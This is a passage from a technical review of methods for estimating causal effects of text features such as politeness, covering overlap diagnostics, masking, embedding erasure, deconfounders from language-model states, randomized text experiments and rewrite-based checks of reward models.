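$$P\big(\alpha \le e(B) \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

D'Amour and colleagues presented this inequality in 2017, and Neubrander and colleagues applied it to learned representations of text in July 2026. With $R$ at 1 percent and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 10 percent of letters, as mentioned earlier. Lowering $R$ to 0.1 percent reduces the limit to 1 percent.

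$R$ is unknown, but any actual classifier has a long-run error rate at least as large, which can be estimated from its errors on new letters. If a classifier gets 20 of 2,000 new letters wrong, its long-run error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, so a cautious analyst would conclude that at most 15 percent of letters are in the range. The analyst should also check how common the feature is. If only 2 percent of letters are polite, a classifier that labels every letter impolite is wrong 2 percent of the time without using the text. Every letter could then have a score of 0.02, which is outside the range but still well above zero.

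High classifier accuracy proves that overlap is poor, but low accuracy doesn't prove that overlap is good, because the classifier may have missed a pattern that a better one would find. Even the best possible classifier can have a high error rate when overlap fails for many letters. Suppose half of the letters have a score of 0.5 and the other half have scores of 0 or 1. The lowest possible error rate is then 25 percent, even though half of the letters have no counterpart. D'Amour and colleagues note that researchers can estimate from data the best $\eta$ compatible with a study, but only with one-sided confidence guarantees.

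Extreme estimated scores prove poor overlap only if the classifier also does well on new letters. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on a single hidden variable, with good overlap by construction. As they gave the propensity model more noisy stand-ins for that variable, like those a text might contain, more of its estimated scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. The true scores can't have become that extreme, because the stand-ins carried no information about treatment beyond what the hidden variable already gave.

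If overlap really is poor, the analyst can drop the letters with extreme scores (trimming). The estimate then describes only the remaining letters, unless politeness has the same effect in every letter. With $R$ at 1 percent, trimming to scores between 0.1 and 0.9 discards at least nine letters in ten. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that change the covariates instead of the sample, and several research groups have since tried this with text.

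### Adjusting for predicted outcomes

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, start from the observation that an analyst doesn't need to adjust for everything in a letter. Words that do nothing but express politeness are part of the treatment. If the analyst could set those words aside and keep the rest, overlap might hold. Nobody can mark exactly which parts of a letter do which job, so they summarise the letter by two predicted outcomes:

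$$q(X) = \big(Q(0,X),\; Q(1,X)\big), \qquad Q(t,x) = E[Y \mid T=t, X=x].$$

To estimate them, they fine-tune DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, with one output fitted to the replies to impolite letters and another fitted to the replies to polite ones. Every letter gets both predictions. A third output predicts politeness during training, to discourage the network from discarding information about confounders. The analyst then estimates the propensity score from the two predictions alone and combines the score and the predictions in a doubly robust estimator. A polite and an impolite letter can have the same pair of predictions, so overlap is possible again.

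This approach requires an extra assumption, that purely courteous words affect clerks only by making the letter polite. For a polite letter, $Q(0,X)$ is the predicted reply if the letter kept the same words but counted as impolite. No such letter exists, so the output fitted to impolite letters has to extrapolate, which makes sense if the assumption holds. The approach also assumes that the text contains all the common causes of politeness and replies, and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended.

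Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect between 57 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the setting. That is too low, but the intervals from an estimator that used only the outcome predictions contained it between 0 and 2 percent of the time. The new method also had less bias in seven of the eight settings.

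Gui and Veitch then repeated Pryzant and colleagues' study of politeness in consumer complaints. They found that polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response before adjustment, and 20.0 points more likely after it, with an interval from 17.1 to 22.9. Pryzant and colleagues had found that polite complaints were 3.0 points more likely to get a timely response before adjustment, and 10.3 points more likely after it. Raw differences involve no causal modelling, so the two teams must have used different complaints or labelled politeness differently. Their adjusted figures therefore can't be used to check each other. Gui and Veitch's interval is also hard to trust, because the intervals in their simulations often missed the true effect.

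The two predictions can also reveal the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues ran Gui and Veitch's method on simulated outcomes for Amazon reviews of health products, where positive or negative words defined the treatment. Only 2 to 6 percent of the reviews had estimated propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst can at least detect this, because the method estimates propensity scores as one of its steps.

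### Masking the words that define the feature

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the treatment words before building the representation. If the word "grateful" helps to define politeness, the analyst deletes it from every letter and computes $B$ from what remains, $W^-$. The key assumption is

$$T \perp W^- \mid Z,$$

meaning that the remaining words reveal politeness only through the other features $Z$ that the analyst wants to adjust for. The propensity score given $B$ is then an average of the propensity scores given $Z$:

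$$P(T=1 \mid B) = E\big[P(T=1 \mid Z) \mid B\big].$$

If the scores given $Z$ all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, their averages do too. Masking therefore can't create an overlap problem that the confounders don't already have.

Neubrander and colleagues tested this on collections of documents generated from topic models, which describe each document by the share of each topic in it. They based the topics on a set of Associated Press articles and reserved one topic for treatment words and one for control words. When they adjusted for all the topic shares, an average of 99.98 percent of documents over 1,000 simulations had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. After they deleted the treatment and control words and fitted the topics again, the figure was 1.7 percent. The true effect was 0.5, and the raw difference between the groups had a bias of 0.110. With inverse propensity weighting, which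 gives each outcome a weight of one over the probability of the treatment received, the bias was 0.090 before the words were deleted and 0.009 after.

Poor overlap affected ordinary regression less. Without masking, the regression's bias was only 0.019, even though almost no document had a comparable counterpart. The simulated outcome was a linear function of the topics, so a linear regression could extrapolate correctly from one group to the other. An analyst with real letters would have no comparable cases to check such an extrapolation against.

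The simulation also made masking easier than it would be in practice. The treatment words appeared in no other topic, and the researchers used the known word lists to decide which topics to mask. With real letters, an analyst may delete "please" and "thank you" but miss "at your earliest convenience". A word like "grateful" might signal both courtesy and a previous good experience with the bank, so deleting it would remove both signals. The method suits features that a list of words can define, and its assumption involves $Z$, which nobody observes in full.

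Deletion also disrupts word order, which language models rely on. For these models, Neubrander and colleagues replace each treatment word with a blank, but the blanks can reveal the treatment. If every polite letter has one blank and no impolite letter has any, counting blanks is enough to tell them apart. The researchers therefore train the network on masked text and then apply it to the original text. Because the treatment words are absent from the training text, the network can't learn to associate them with the label, but the proof for deletion no longer applies.

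They also penalize propensity scores outside a chosen range, adjusting the strength of the penalty with the aim of keeping 90 percent of the validation documents inside it. In simulations with Amazon reviews, 87 to 98 percent of the documents had scores between 0.1 and 0.9. This is weak evidence of overlap, because training pushed the scores towards that result. About 87 percent of the reviews were positive, so accurate scores would have to average about 0.87, just below the upper limit. If nearly all of them are also under 0.9, they can't vary much according to which products attract praise.

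In these simulations with a binary outcome, masking cut the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak and from 0.235 to 0.100 when confounding was strong. But the researchers had extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking couldn't have removed them. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when treatment words also carry information about confounders.

Neubrander and colleagues also applied the masking method to 8,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, asking whether hedged wording made a timely response less likely than confident wording did. The raw difference was −3.3 percentage points. With masking, the estimate was −0.6, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3, and every document had a score between 0.1 and 0.9. Gui and Veitch's method gave 0.3 or −1.7, depending on how the researchers handled extreme scores, and 71 percent of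 its scores were in that range. Neubrander and colleagues conclude that hedging has no effect.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The interval from masking includes the raw difference of −3.3, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The way they chose the complaints may also have pulled the estimates towards zero. They paired each complaint that got a late response with the most similar one that got a timely response, and kept the 4,000 closest pairs. If their measure of similarity picks up hedging, the complaints in a pair will tend to contain similar amounts of it. Hedging would then look unrelated to whether the response was timely, even if it had an effect.

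### Erasing the feature from the representation

Another approach leaves the text alone and edits the embedding. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, present a way to remove a label from an embedding so that no linear classifier can recover it. They designed it for purposes such as preventing a classifier from using gender, not for estimating causal effects. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average embedding, which is equivalent to

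$$\mathrm{Cov}(B', T) = 0,$$

where $B'$ is the edited embedding. LEACE first rescales the embedding so that it varies equally in all directions. It then removes the direction that correlates with the label and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve zero covariance, this one changes the embedding least.

Erasure makes a linear overlap check pass, but it also undoes the adjustment. Politeness has no correlation with $B'$, so when $B'$ is added to a linear regression of replies on politeness, the coefficient on politeness is still the raw difference between polite and impolite letters. Weighting doesn't adjust for anything either, because a logistic regression of politeness on $B'$ gives every letter the same propensity score. In Neubrander and colleagues' topic simulation, only 0.02 percent of documents had extreme scores after LEACE, but the bias was 0.110 with all three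 estimators they tried, the same as with no adjustment.

Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so the direction that LEACE removes contains both courteous phrasing and whatever else is more common in polite letters. If $B$ recorded only whether a letter quotes its account number, LEACE would erase that information completely.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict arises more generally while studying the privacy of medical images. If politeness and account numbers are associated in the letters, erasing politeness from the embedding must either destroy all linear information about whether a letter quotes an account number or leave politeness linearly detectable among letters that are alike in whether they quote one. In experiments with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the second problem persisted in every model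 after LEACE.

He and colleagues also point out that a common check on erasure is uninformative. If an analyst fits LEACE to some data and then trains a linear classifier to recover the label from the same data, the classifier will perform at chance by construction. Testing on new data does show whether that classifier can recover the label, but a nonlinear one may still succeed.

Their own method removes differences in the sensitive attribute separately within each group that shares a task label. For the letters, it would erase politeness separately among those with and without account numbers, which would preserve the difference that the analyst needs to adjust for. But fitting the method requires a record of the confounder for every letter used, and an analyst with that record could adjust for the confounder directly.

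### Steering texts and residualising their embeddings

Feldman and colleagues combine a method for generating texts with another way of editing embeddings. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally with recognisable meanings. They start with labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at city council meetings, and find the features that best distinguish the labels. A researcher then selects the ones worth testing.

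To steer a text, they ask a language model to respond to a comment and strengthen the chosen feature while it writes. If $a$ is the model's internal activity at some point and $w$ is the direction that the autoencoder assigns to the feature, they replace $a$ with

$$a' = a + s\,\lVert a \rVert\, w,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. They then measure how strongly the feature is present in the finished text, and ask another language model to rate the text's coherence. A good feature for an experiment responds steadily to steering without making the text incoherent. Features from the middle layers of the models generally scored best. They produced 607,500 texts in this way, and for each feature treated the fifth of the texts with the highest measured intensity as having the feature and the lowest fifth as lacking it.

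Steering can change more than the intended feature. In one example, steering strengthens a feature related to insults in replies to a resident who wants to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply supports the ban. At a moderate strength it politely opposes the ban, and at a higher strength it becomes abusive. Readers might react to the change of position as well as to the insults.

The obvious remedy is to adjust for the embedding, but the full embedding reveals the treatment. Feldman and colleagues therefore residualise it. They take each number in the embedding, predict it from the treatment, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted values. They use random forests, a flexible prediction method, but the treatment is either 0 or 1, so the best prediction is just the average of that number in each group. Residualising subtracts those averages:

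$$\tilde B_i = B_i - \bar B_{T_i}.$$

Every number then averages zero in both groups. This is the condition LEACE imposes, so the objection to LEACE applies here too.

The account numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose again that half of the letters are polite, and that 80 percent of polite letters and 30 percent of impolite ones quote the number. Code the number as 1 if present and 0 if absent. After residualising, polite letters have a value of 0.2 with the number and −0.8 without it, and impolite letters have 0.7 and −0.3. Quoting the number is worth 40 points in both groups, so linear regressions of the reply rate give

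$$\text{polite: } 72 + 40\tilde B, \qquad \text{impolite: } 42 + 40\tilde B.$$

The estimated effect of politeness is 30 points at every value of $\tilde B$. This equals the raw difference, but the isolated effect is 10 points. Polite and non-polite letters with the same $\tilde B$ differ by 0.5 in the original variable, which adds 0.5 × 40 = 20 points to the estimate.

Residualising has also damaged overlap in this example. Before residualising, 73 percent of the letters with an account number were polite, compared with 22 percent of those without, so polite and impolite letters both had plenty of counterparts. Afterwards, each of the four values occurs only in polite letters or only in impolite ones. A flexible classifier can therefore tell the two groups apart every time, although a linear classifier can't. Embeddings contain many continuous values, so the separation would rarely be this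 clean, but the result of the check can still depend on the type of classifier.

Feldman and colleagues bound the bias from imperfect controls. Let $\delta$ limit how much the other features of the text differ between the two groups when the controls are equal, and let $L$ limit how fast the expected outcome changes with those features. The bias is then at most $2L\delta$, though their proof gives the tighter bound $L\delta$. The $2L\delta$ bound is correct, but it doesn't show that residualising makes $\delta$ small. Measuring $\delta$ would require the features that nobody has separated from the embedding, so the bound resembles the omitted-variable bounds that econometricians use for hidden confounders.

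Their design offers some protection. Each original comment contributes texts to both groups, and they weight the texts so that differences between the original comments can't bias the result. Only steering can then make the two groups differ systematically. They prove that the raw comparison would be enough if steering changed only the intended feature, so residualising would not be needed to remove bias. If steering also changes the position a reply takes, the analyst needs information about that change, but residualising subtracts the average change from the controls.

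Their simulations can't show whether residualising preserves real confounders, because they generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. The controls therefore contained everything that affected the outcome apart from the treatment, and the groups already had nearly equal averages on them. Under these conditions, residualised embeddings gave much less bias than full ones, which shows that adjusting for a full embedding can do harm.

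They also tried dropping the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This component contained most of the information about treatment that residualising removed, especially for features that responded well to steering. Dropping it doesn't subtract group averages from the rest of the embedding, so the argument about linear regression doesn't apply exactly. But dropping the component still discards any confounder that lies in the same direction.

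### Passing the check by discarding information

Overlap depends on the representation $B$, so an analyst can always improve it by choosing a $B$ that records less. An analyst who chose by overlap alone would pick a $B$ that records nothing. If half of the letters are polite, every propensity score is then 0.5 and overlap is perfect, but the estimated effect is the raw difference of 30 points. If $B$ records the account number, the scores are 0.73 and 0.22 and the estimate is the correct 10 points. If $B$ records every word, the scores are 0 and 1, and there are no comparable polite and impolite letters.

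Zhang and Cai propose a test that can detect when a representation has discarded too much information. It is meant for medical notes, where the text contains confounders and the treatment is something else, such as a drug. Their method keeps a small number of words and uses them to predict both treatment and outcome. If the errors of the two predictions depend on each other, then, under certain assumptions about the noise in the outcome, the chosen words are not sufficient. Zhang and Cai are clear that independent errors don't prove that the words are sufficient.

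The test would be less useful for politeness. If the chosen words include the courteous ones, they predict politeness perfectly, so the prediction error is always zero. Nothing can depend on an error that never varies, so the representation with the worst overlap passes. The test can also miss a confounder that the chosen words leave out. It measures how far each outcome is from the average for its treatment, so it can't detect a missing confounder that only shifts those averages.

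Neubrander and colleagues say that a good representation should predict the treatment about as well as the true confounders do. In the example, the account number is the only confounder, and the best classifier that uses it misclassifies 25 percent of letters: the 15 percent that are impolite but quote the number, and the 10 percent that are polite but don't. A representation with a higher minimum error must have lost some information about the account number, while one with a lower minimum error has picked up something more, such as the courteous phrases themselves. We know that 25 percent is the right figure only because we invented the letters. With real complaints, the analyst would need to know the confounders to calculate it.

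## Ruling out other features of the same text

Propensity scores can show whether polite and impolite letters are comparable on the features in $B$, but not whether $B$ contains the right features. Researchers who hand out letters at random in an experiment don't have to adjust for anything about the clerks, but they still face this problem. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, proved that assigning texts at random is not enough to identify the effect of a feature inside them.

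### What random assignment leaves open

As before, $T = g(X)$ is the politeness of letter $X$, and $Z$ is everything else in the letter that affects the reply. Write $Z = h(X)$. The researcher chooses the rule $g$ but doesn't know $h$. Fong and Grimmer make four assumptions:

- Each clerk's reply depends only on the letter that clerk received.
- The researcher assigns letters at random, and any letter could have gone to any clerk.
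- Politeness and $Z$ together determine the average reply, and every value of $Z$ occurs in both polite and impolite letters.
- Either politeness is unrelated to $Z$, or $Z$ has no effect on the average reply.

Under these assumptions, the raw difference between polite and impolite letters equals the isolated effect:

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = \sum_z \big(E[Y(1,z)] - E[Y(0,z)]\big)\,P(Z=z).$$

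An experimenter can randomise the letters and keep clerks from seeing each other's mail, but neither precaution helps satisfy the last assumption, which concerns how features occur together in the letters.

Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for campaign ads. Negative ads reduce turnout from 50 to 39 percent if they focus on policy, and from 40 to 35 percent if they don't. Half of all ads focus on policy, so the average effect is −8 percentage points. But only a quarter of the negative ads focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Turnout is therefore 36 percent among people who see negative ads and 46.7 percent among everyone else. The raw difference is −10.7 points, even though each person saw a randomly chosen ad.

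Many published experiments have this weakness. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text treatments that appeared in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66 percent of the 29 survey experiments, some unmeasured feature could have changed along with the feature of interest, a problem they call aliasing. One study of appeals to ethnic identity compared a message urging people to vote with a message urging them to recycle. Only the first encouraged voting or mentioned the month of the election, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ethnic appeal.

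Politeness can't be unrelated to every other feature of the text. If we switch the label on a fifth of the polite letters and a fifth of the impolite ones, the new label is also a function of the text. It is strongly correlated with politeness and will appear to affect replies if politeness does. Fong and Grimmer therefore have to assume that some limited set of features accounts for readers' responses. They consider this plausible but acknowledge that no data can test it.

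### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a company sends each of its texts to one randomly chosen reader. Half of the texts are polite. Readers approve of 60 percent of the polite texts and 50 percent of the others.

In world A, politeness adds 10 points to approval. In world B it adds nothing, but warmth, which nobody has measured, adds 20 points to a base of 45 percent. Warmth occurs in 75 percent of polite texts and 25 percent of the others, so world B's approval rates are

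$$45 + 0.75 \times 20 = 60, \qquad 45 + 0.25 \times 20 = 50.$$

The texts are the same in both worlds, so warmth is equally common in both, but it has no effect in world A. The company records only whether each text was polite and whether the reader approved. In both worlds, 30 percent of records are polite with approval, 20 percent are polite without approval, 25 percent are not polite with approval, and 25 percent are not polite without approval.

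As with the two banks earlier, no test of these records can distinguish world A from world B. A test that falsely reports confounding in world A at most 5 percent of the time will detect the real confounding in world B at most 5 percent of the time.

Unlike the second bank's unrecorded receipts, warmth is in the text. The company can go back and code it, and the two worlds then look different:

| Type of text | Approval in world A | Approval in world B |
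|---|---|---|
| Polite and warm | 60% | 65% |
| Polite, not warm | 60% | 45% |
| Warm, not polite | 50% | 65% |
| Neither | 50% | 45% |

A few thousand texts would be enough to tell these patterns apart. For Fong and Grimmer, the main advantage of working with text is that researchers can usually measure a confounding feature if they think of it. But they can't check for features they haven't thought of. If the coded data match world A, warmth is not the explanation, but clarity could be. Whether or not the texts are warm, clear texts might get 20 points more approval and make up 75 percent of polite texts and 25 percent of the others.

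The company could also show each text to 100 readers, which can reveal that the analysis is missing a feature even if nobody has guessed which one. In world A, every polite text has a true approval rate of 60 percent, and chance would make the measured rates vary by about 5 points. In world B, three quarters of the polite texts have a true rate of 65 percent and the rest have a true rate of 45 percent, so the measured rates would vary far more than chance alone would produce.

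Comparing responses to texts that share the same measured features can refute the assumption that unmeasured features have no effect. Egami and colleagues made this kind of assumption in the 2018 version of their paper, which required any two texts with the same measured features to get the same average response. In their example of how it could fail, two biographies both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Testing both versions on enough readers would show whether the addition matters.

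In practice, texts with the same label will almost always get different responses. This variation shows that other features affect readers, but not that those features are more common in polite texts, so the raw difference in responses could still correctly estimate the effect of politeness. If texts with the same label all got the same response, only features that always accompany politeness could still bias that estimate.

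### Features discovered in the same data

So far the researcher has known in advance which feature to study. But often the researcher looks through the texts and responses for features that seem to matter, and then uses the same data to estimate their effects.

If the researcher picks text features because they predict the replies, the estimate has no fixed target. Assigning the letters to other clerks would have produced other replies, which could have led the researcher to pick other features. The same problem appears in the simplest example that Egami and colleagues give, where the text is the outcome. Four people write something, two of them after receiving a treatment. The researcher finds either two topics or four in their writing, depending on which two people were treated.

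Discovering features can also lead to overfitting, for the same reason that balance tests on many traits produce false alarms. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated features that have no effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level.

Splitting the data, as Egami and colleagues propose, solves both problems if the researcher uses the second part only once. The definition of the feature then doesn't depend on the second part, and a pattern that arose by chance in the first part has only the usual 5 percent chance of looking significant in the second. However, setting aside half of the data for discovery makes the estimate less precise, increasing its standard error by about 41 percent.

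The rule that the second part can be used only once can force researchers to collect new data. In a study of what people write about punishing illegal immigration, Egami and colleagues applied their codebook to the second half and realised that some of their topic labels were wrong. Relabelling the topics at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran another experiment with 1,000 people.

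Splitting the sample doesn't remove within-text confounding, because both halves come from the same collection of texts. In world B, warmth is equally common among the polite texts in both halves. A researcher who discovers politeness in the first half will therefore find the 10-point gap again in the second, even though politeness doesn't cause it.

Fong and Grimmer ran into this problem with Donald Trump's tweets. The polling company YouGov had asked Americans to rate his tweets during 2017, and the combined ratings ran from −200 to 200. Fong and Grimmer used an algorithm to find five features in two thirds of the data, including attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton. From the remaining 752 tweets, they first estimated that such attacks lowered ratings by 45 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. But the attacking tweets also contained positive language less often, and adjusting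 for this shrank the estimated reductions to 34 and 15 points.

It isn't clear that they should have adjusted. Elsewhere in the paper, they advise researchers not to adjust for consequences of the feature. Their example is the tone of a negative ad, which they regard as part of what makes it negative. It is also hard to attack someone in positive language. Whether the answer for Democrats is 34 or 45 depends on what counts as an attack, which researchers can't determine from the ratings.

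Discovered features are also often mixtures. Another of the five combined Trump's economic record with his support for Luther Strange, a Senate candidate. Even a perfect estimate of that feature's effect wouldn't show which part readers responded to.

### Many texts for each feature

No test can rule out every other feature, so researchers have looked for designs that make confounding less likely. In the review of journal articles, 97 percent of the survey experiments used a single text for each condition. Such an experiment compares only two texts, no matter how many people take part, and any difference between the texts could explain the result.

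Even if the two texts differ only in politeness, the result may not apply to other texts. In the earlier example, politeness adds 20 points if the letter quotes an account number and has no effect if it doesn't. An experiment with one pair of letters would find an effect of either 20 points or zero, depending on whether that pair quoted an account number.

Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts for each condition. In their experiment, they tested whether Americans become more supportive of protesters in Hong Kong when they read about commitments the United States made to the territory in a 1992 law. Each text combined two or three arguments, such as those about the protesters' bravery or the threat from China. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the argument about the American commitments and many versions of the others, which gave 555,660 possible texts. Readers rated from 0 to 100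 how strongly they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

The commitment argument raised support by 5.2 points (standard error 1.7) in December 2019 and by 2.7 points (standard error 1.2) in a repeat in October 2020. The six other arguments had no detectable effect in either experiment. Adding any of them also made a text one argument longer, so if length alone persuaded people, these arguments should have raised support too.

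The design also let Fong and Grimmer address an objection after the experiment. Many of the texts mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s, which might make a commitment seem long-standing or outdated. Fong and Grimmer coded the dates and found that they were more common in texts with the commitment argument. Adjusting for them changed the estimates only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5. If there had been one text per condition and only the commitment text had contained a date, no adjustment could have separated the effect of the date from that of the commitment argument.

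The researchers constructed the texts at random, which made the commitment argument nearly unrelated to the other arguments. This satisfied part of the assumption by design, but it couldn't rule out features that come with the argument itself, such as dates or words like "freedom". The researchers can adjust for those features only if someone notices them and the texts vary enough.

### Matched texts from writers and editors

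In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) try to hold the other features constant without listing them. They study intellectual humility, which they define as respecting other people's beliefs, considering counterarguments and admitting uncertainty or the limits of one's own knowledge.

One group of participants, the writers, gave their opinions on gun control, climate change or immigration. The researchers asked some of them to write humbly and others not to, which produced 176 humble texts and 167 that were not humble. A second group, the editors, reversed the humility of each text and tried to change nothing else. Finally, 1,400 evaluators gave 6,994 ratings of the resulting 1,830 texts.

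The analysis compares each original with its own edits. If $\bar Y_{i1}$ is the average rating of the humble versions of text $i$ and $\bar Y_{i0}$ is the average rating of the other versions, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar Y_{i1} - \bar Y_{i0}\big).$$

Features that all versions of a text share, such as its topic or main argument, cancel out of the difference. Tierney and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if evaluators receive texts at random and every edit changes humility and nothing else that matters.

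On a five-point scale, humility made arguments seem 0.57 points less aggressive, but 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive to evaluators. It had no clear effect on how articulate the arguments seemed, how enjoyable a conversation with their author would be, or how persuasive evaluators thought others would find them.

The researchers checked the edits by asking evaluators to rate the texts' humility from 0 to 100. They dropped edits that had moved humility in the wrong direction and originals left with no usable edits, which reduced the sample to 1,682 texts. The proof requires that the editors left everything else unchanged, but this check shows only that they changed humility.

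Their example of a successful edit raises doubts about that. The edit lengthened an argument for gun control from 25 words to 38 and changed the demand that it be passed "immediately" to "soon". Perhaps a humble writer is bound to sound less urgent, in which case urgency is part of the treatment. If not, some of the loss of persuasiveness could come from weaker demands or longer sentences. Readers can at least inspect the pairs and argue about such changes, which they can't do with the numbers in an embedding.

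Tierney and colleagues also used the matched pairs to test methods that adjust for text statistically. They made respectfulness a strong confounder by selecting texts based on how respectful they were and altering the ratings. Inverse propensity weighting based on simple word counts came close to the matched-pair estimate. The language-model methods of Pryzant and colleagues and of Gui and Veitch did not, apparently because their representations had encoded the treatment.

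Respectfulness is an odd choice of confounder, though, because the study's definition of humility includes respect for other people's beliefs. Holding respectfulness fixed would remove part of the treatment. In the matched pairs, respectfulness also changed whenever humility did, so the pairs may not be the right benchmark for a method that adjusts for respectfulness.

### Texts with a known internal representation

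Imai and Nakamura use a language model instead of editors. The model either writes new texts or repeats existing ones word for word, while the researcher records its internal state $R$. The researcher then assigns the texts to readers at random. The benefit of using a model comes from knowing $R$. Generating the texts doesn't remove confounding by itself, because asking for a biography with military service may also change the candidate's education or family life.

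The researcher sets the model to generate text deterministically, so the text and all its features are functions of $R$, including the features in $Z$ that nobody has named. An embedding from a separate model is not guaranteed to determine every feature, since it may leave out something that readers respond to.

Adjusting for all of $R$ would destroy overlap, because $R$ determines the treatment as well. Imai and Nakamura therefore look for a smaller summary $f(R)$, which they call a deconfounder. It must predict the outcome as well as $R$ does once the treatment is known:

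$$E[Y \mid T, f(R)] = E[Y \mid T, R].$$

At least one such summary exists, because $Z$ itself qualifies. Their main result is that, under their assumptions, adjusting for any deconfounder gives the average effect:

$$\tau = E\big[\,E(Y \mid T=1, f(R)) - E(Y \mid T=0, f(R))\,\big].$$

The analyst therefore doesn't have to recover the true confounding features. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) extends this result to texts made up of a sequence of segments.

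To find $f(R)$, they train a neural network with one shared layer and two outputs, one predicting responses to texts with the feature and the other to texts without it. They estimate propensity scores from $f(R)$ only after this training, because training the network to predict the treatment at the same time would make $f(R)$ more likely to encode the treatment.

They applied the method to 5,291 ratings of congressional candidates' biographies, 7 percent of them for biographies that mentioned military service. They had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, repeat each biography. The estimated effect of military service was 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Pryzant and colleagues' method gave −4.3, and Gui and Veitch's gave 45.7. An effect of 45.7 points is hard to believe, and all the propensity scores behind it were below 0.01 or above 0.99. But nobody knows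 the true effect, so the plausibility of 4.9 is only weak evidence that the method worked.

The guarantee is also weaker in the application. The full internal state contains thousands of numbers for every token in the text, and Imai and Nakamura kept only the 4,096 for the last token. These numbers often summarise a text well, but they are not guaranteed to contain every feature that affects readers. Imai and Nakamura suggest a sensitivity analysis when the confounding features may be too complex for the last token to capture.

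### Whether data could refute separability

The result depends on the separability condition introduced earlier. Imai and Nakamura require that no function of $Z$ determine $T$ and that $Z$ not vary as a function of $T$.

Data can provide evidence against the first part. If $Z$ determined politeness, a good deconfounder would predict politeness perfectly, and the propensity scores would cluster near 0 and 1. Imai and Nakamura also recommend a score that measures whether the deconfounder covers the same range of values in both groups, where 0 means no detectable problem. In the military study, the score was 0.10 for their method and 0.41 for the methods based on BERT. Bad results on these checks could also mean that the network learned a poor summary, so they don't refute separability on their own.

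The second part is much harder to test, and world B shows why. Let $M$ equal 1 if a text's warmth matches its politeness, meaning that the text is both polite and warm or neither. Anyone who knows $T$ and $M$ can work out whether the text is warm, so $M$ predicts approval exactly as well as warmth does. Both satisfy the equation for a deconfounder. But they give different answers. Holding warmth fixed, politeness has no effect. Holding $M$ fixed, politeness adds 20 points when $M=1$, which is true of 75 percent of texts, and subtracts 20 points when $M=0$:

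$$0.75 \times 20 - 0.25 \times 20 = 10.$$

The network's training objective doesn't favor warmth over $M$. The propensity scores don't either. They are 0.75 and 0.25 given warmth and 0.5 given $M$, so $M$ has the better overlap. Data from more readers wouldn't show which of the two to choose, even if the researcher knew the exact approval rate of every text.

Separability is meant to exclude the artificial feature $M$ because $M$ depends on politeness, but the formal definition doesn't distinguish $M$ from warmth. $M$ is a function of politeness and warmth, and warmth is a function of politeness and $M$, so the definition, taken literally, excludes both. The reason to favour warmth is the causal judgement that a writer can make a text less polite without changing its warmth. Fong and Grimmer's result requires the same judgement. $M$ is unrelated to politeness in world B, so their assumptions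 hold if $Z$ is $M$, and the raw difference of 10 points is then the "correct" effect.

Tierney and colleagues call Imai and Nakamura's identifying assumption untestable, although they describe it as a condition on the number of dimensions rather than as separability. Imai and Nakamura do propose a test, which requires new texts and new responses. A person or a language model changes only the feature of interest, readers respond to the altered texts, and the researcher compares the new estimate with the original one. In world B, if an editor removed the politeness and kept the warmth, approval would not change, which would show that an original estimate of 10 points was wrong. But if the editor also made some of the texts colder, so that warmth fell from 75 to 25 percent, approval would drop by 10 points and appear to confirm the original estimate.

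## Testing by rewriting one feature at a time

In world B, an editor who removed only the politeness would reveal that its apparent effect is false, even if nobody had considered warmth as a confounder. Editing is therefore the closest available method to a direct check for confounding within the text.

The check is less reliable when the edit changes more than the intended feature. Language models can rewrite texts easily, but a model that removes politeness may also correct the spelling, tidy the formatting or make the tone colder. These off-target changes reintroduce confounding because they occur together with the change in politeness.

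### Rewriting there and back

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for studies of reward models. A language model rewrites each answer to flip the feature, then rewrites the result to flip the feature back. The analyst compares the scores of these two rewrites and ignores the original's score. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both texts in the comparison have correct spelling.

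One of their examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The feature is whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The original scores −7.6. When GPT-4o, the rewriter, makes the review start with a consonant, it also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. When it restores the opening vowel, the spelling stays correct and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the single rewrite gives

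$$-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0,$$

so an opening vowel appears to cost two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives

$$-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0.$$

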